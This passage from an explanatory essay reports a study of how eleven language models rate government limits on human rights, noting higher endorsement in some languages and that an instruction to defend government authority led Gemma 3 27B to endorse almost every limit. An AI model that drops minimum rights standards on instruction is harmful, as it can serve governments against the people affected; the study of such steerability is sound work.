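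A high score isn't necessarily bad, because the declaration allows governments to limit rights by law for purposes such as public order and the general welfare. Few people would object to a curfew during a flood, for example. The study has no correct answers to compare the models with, only four people's ratings of 20 scenarios. The written responses of nine of the eleven models differed significantly from these ratings, mostly by endorsing the limits more.

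The differences between languages are harder to excuse, because the scenarios were the same. Poor translation could explain some of the results in Zulu, but translating the scenarios back into English mostly preserved their meaning. We also can't treat the higher scores in Hindi as successful adaptation to India, because Samway and colleagues didn't compare the scores with Indian opinion, and a person who writes in Hindi hasn't asked for weaker rights. GPT-4.1 scored the responses, which adds some uncertainty. Two people who scored 100 of them agreed exactly on only 56 percent, though they were within one point of each other on 95 percent.

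Every scenario in the study involves a government and "people" in general, so it can't directly show how models treat this section's two cases, a persecuted minority and a custom that neighbours enforce.

An instruction can easily change a model's position. Samway and colleagues told models to act as a staunch defender either of individual rights or of government authority. In English, scores under the two instructions differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Without these instructions, Gemma 3 27B was one of the models least willing to endorse limits on rights, with an average of 2.27, but as a defender of government authority it endorsed almost everything, with an average close to 5. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 under the same instruction. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But a government that builds a chatbot on a company's model can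 write such an instruction itself, and whether the chatbot then keeps to any minimum standard may depend on which model the government chose.
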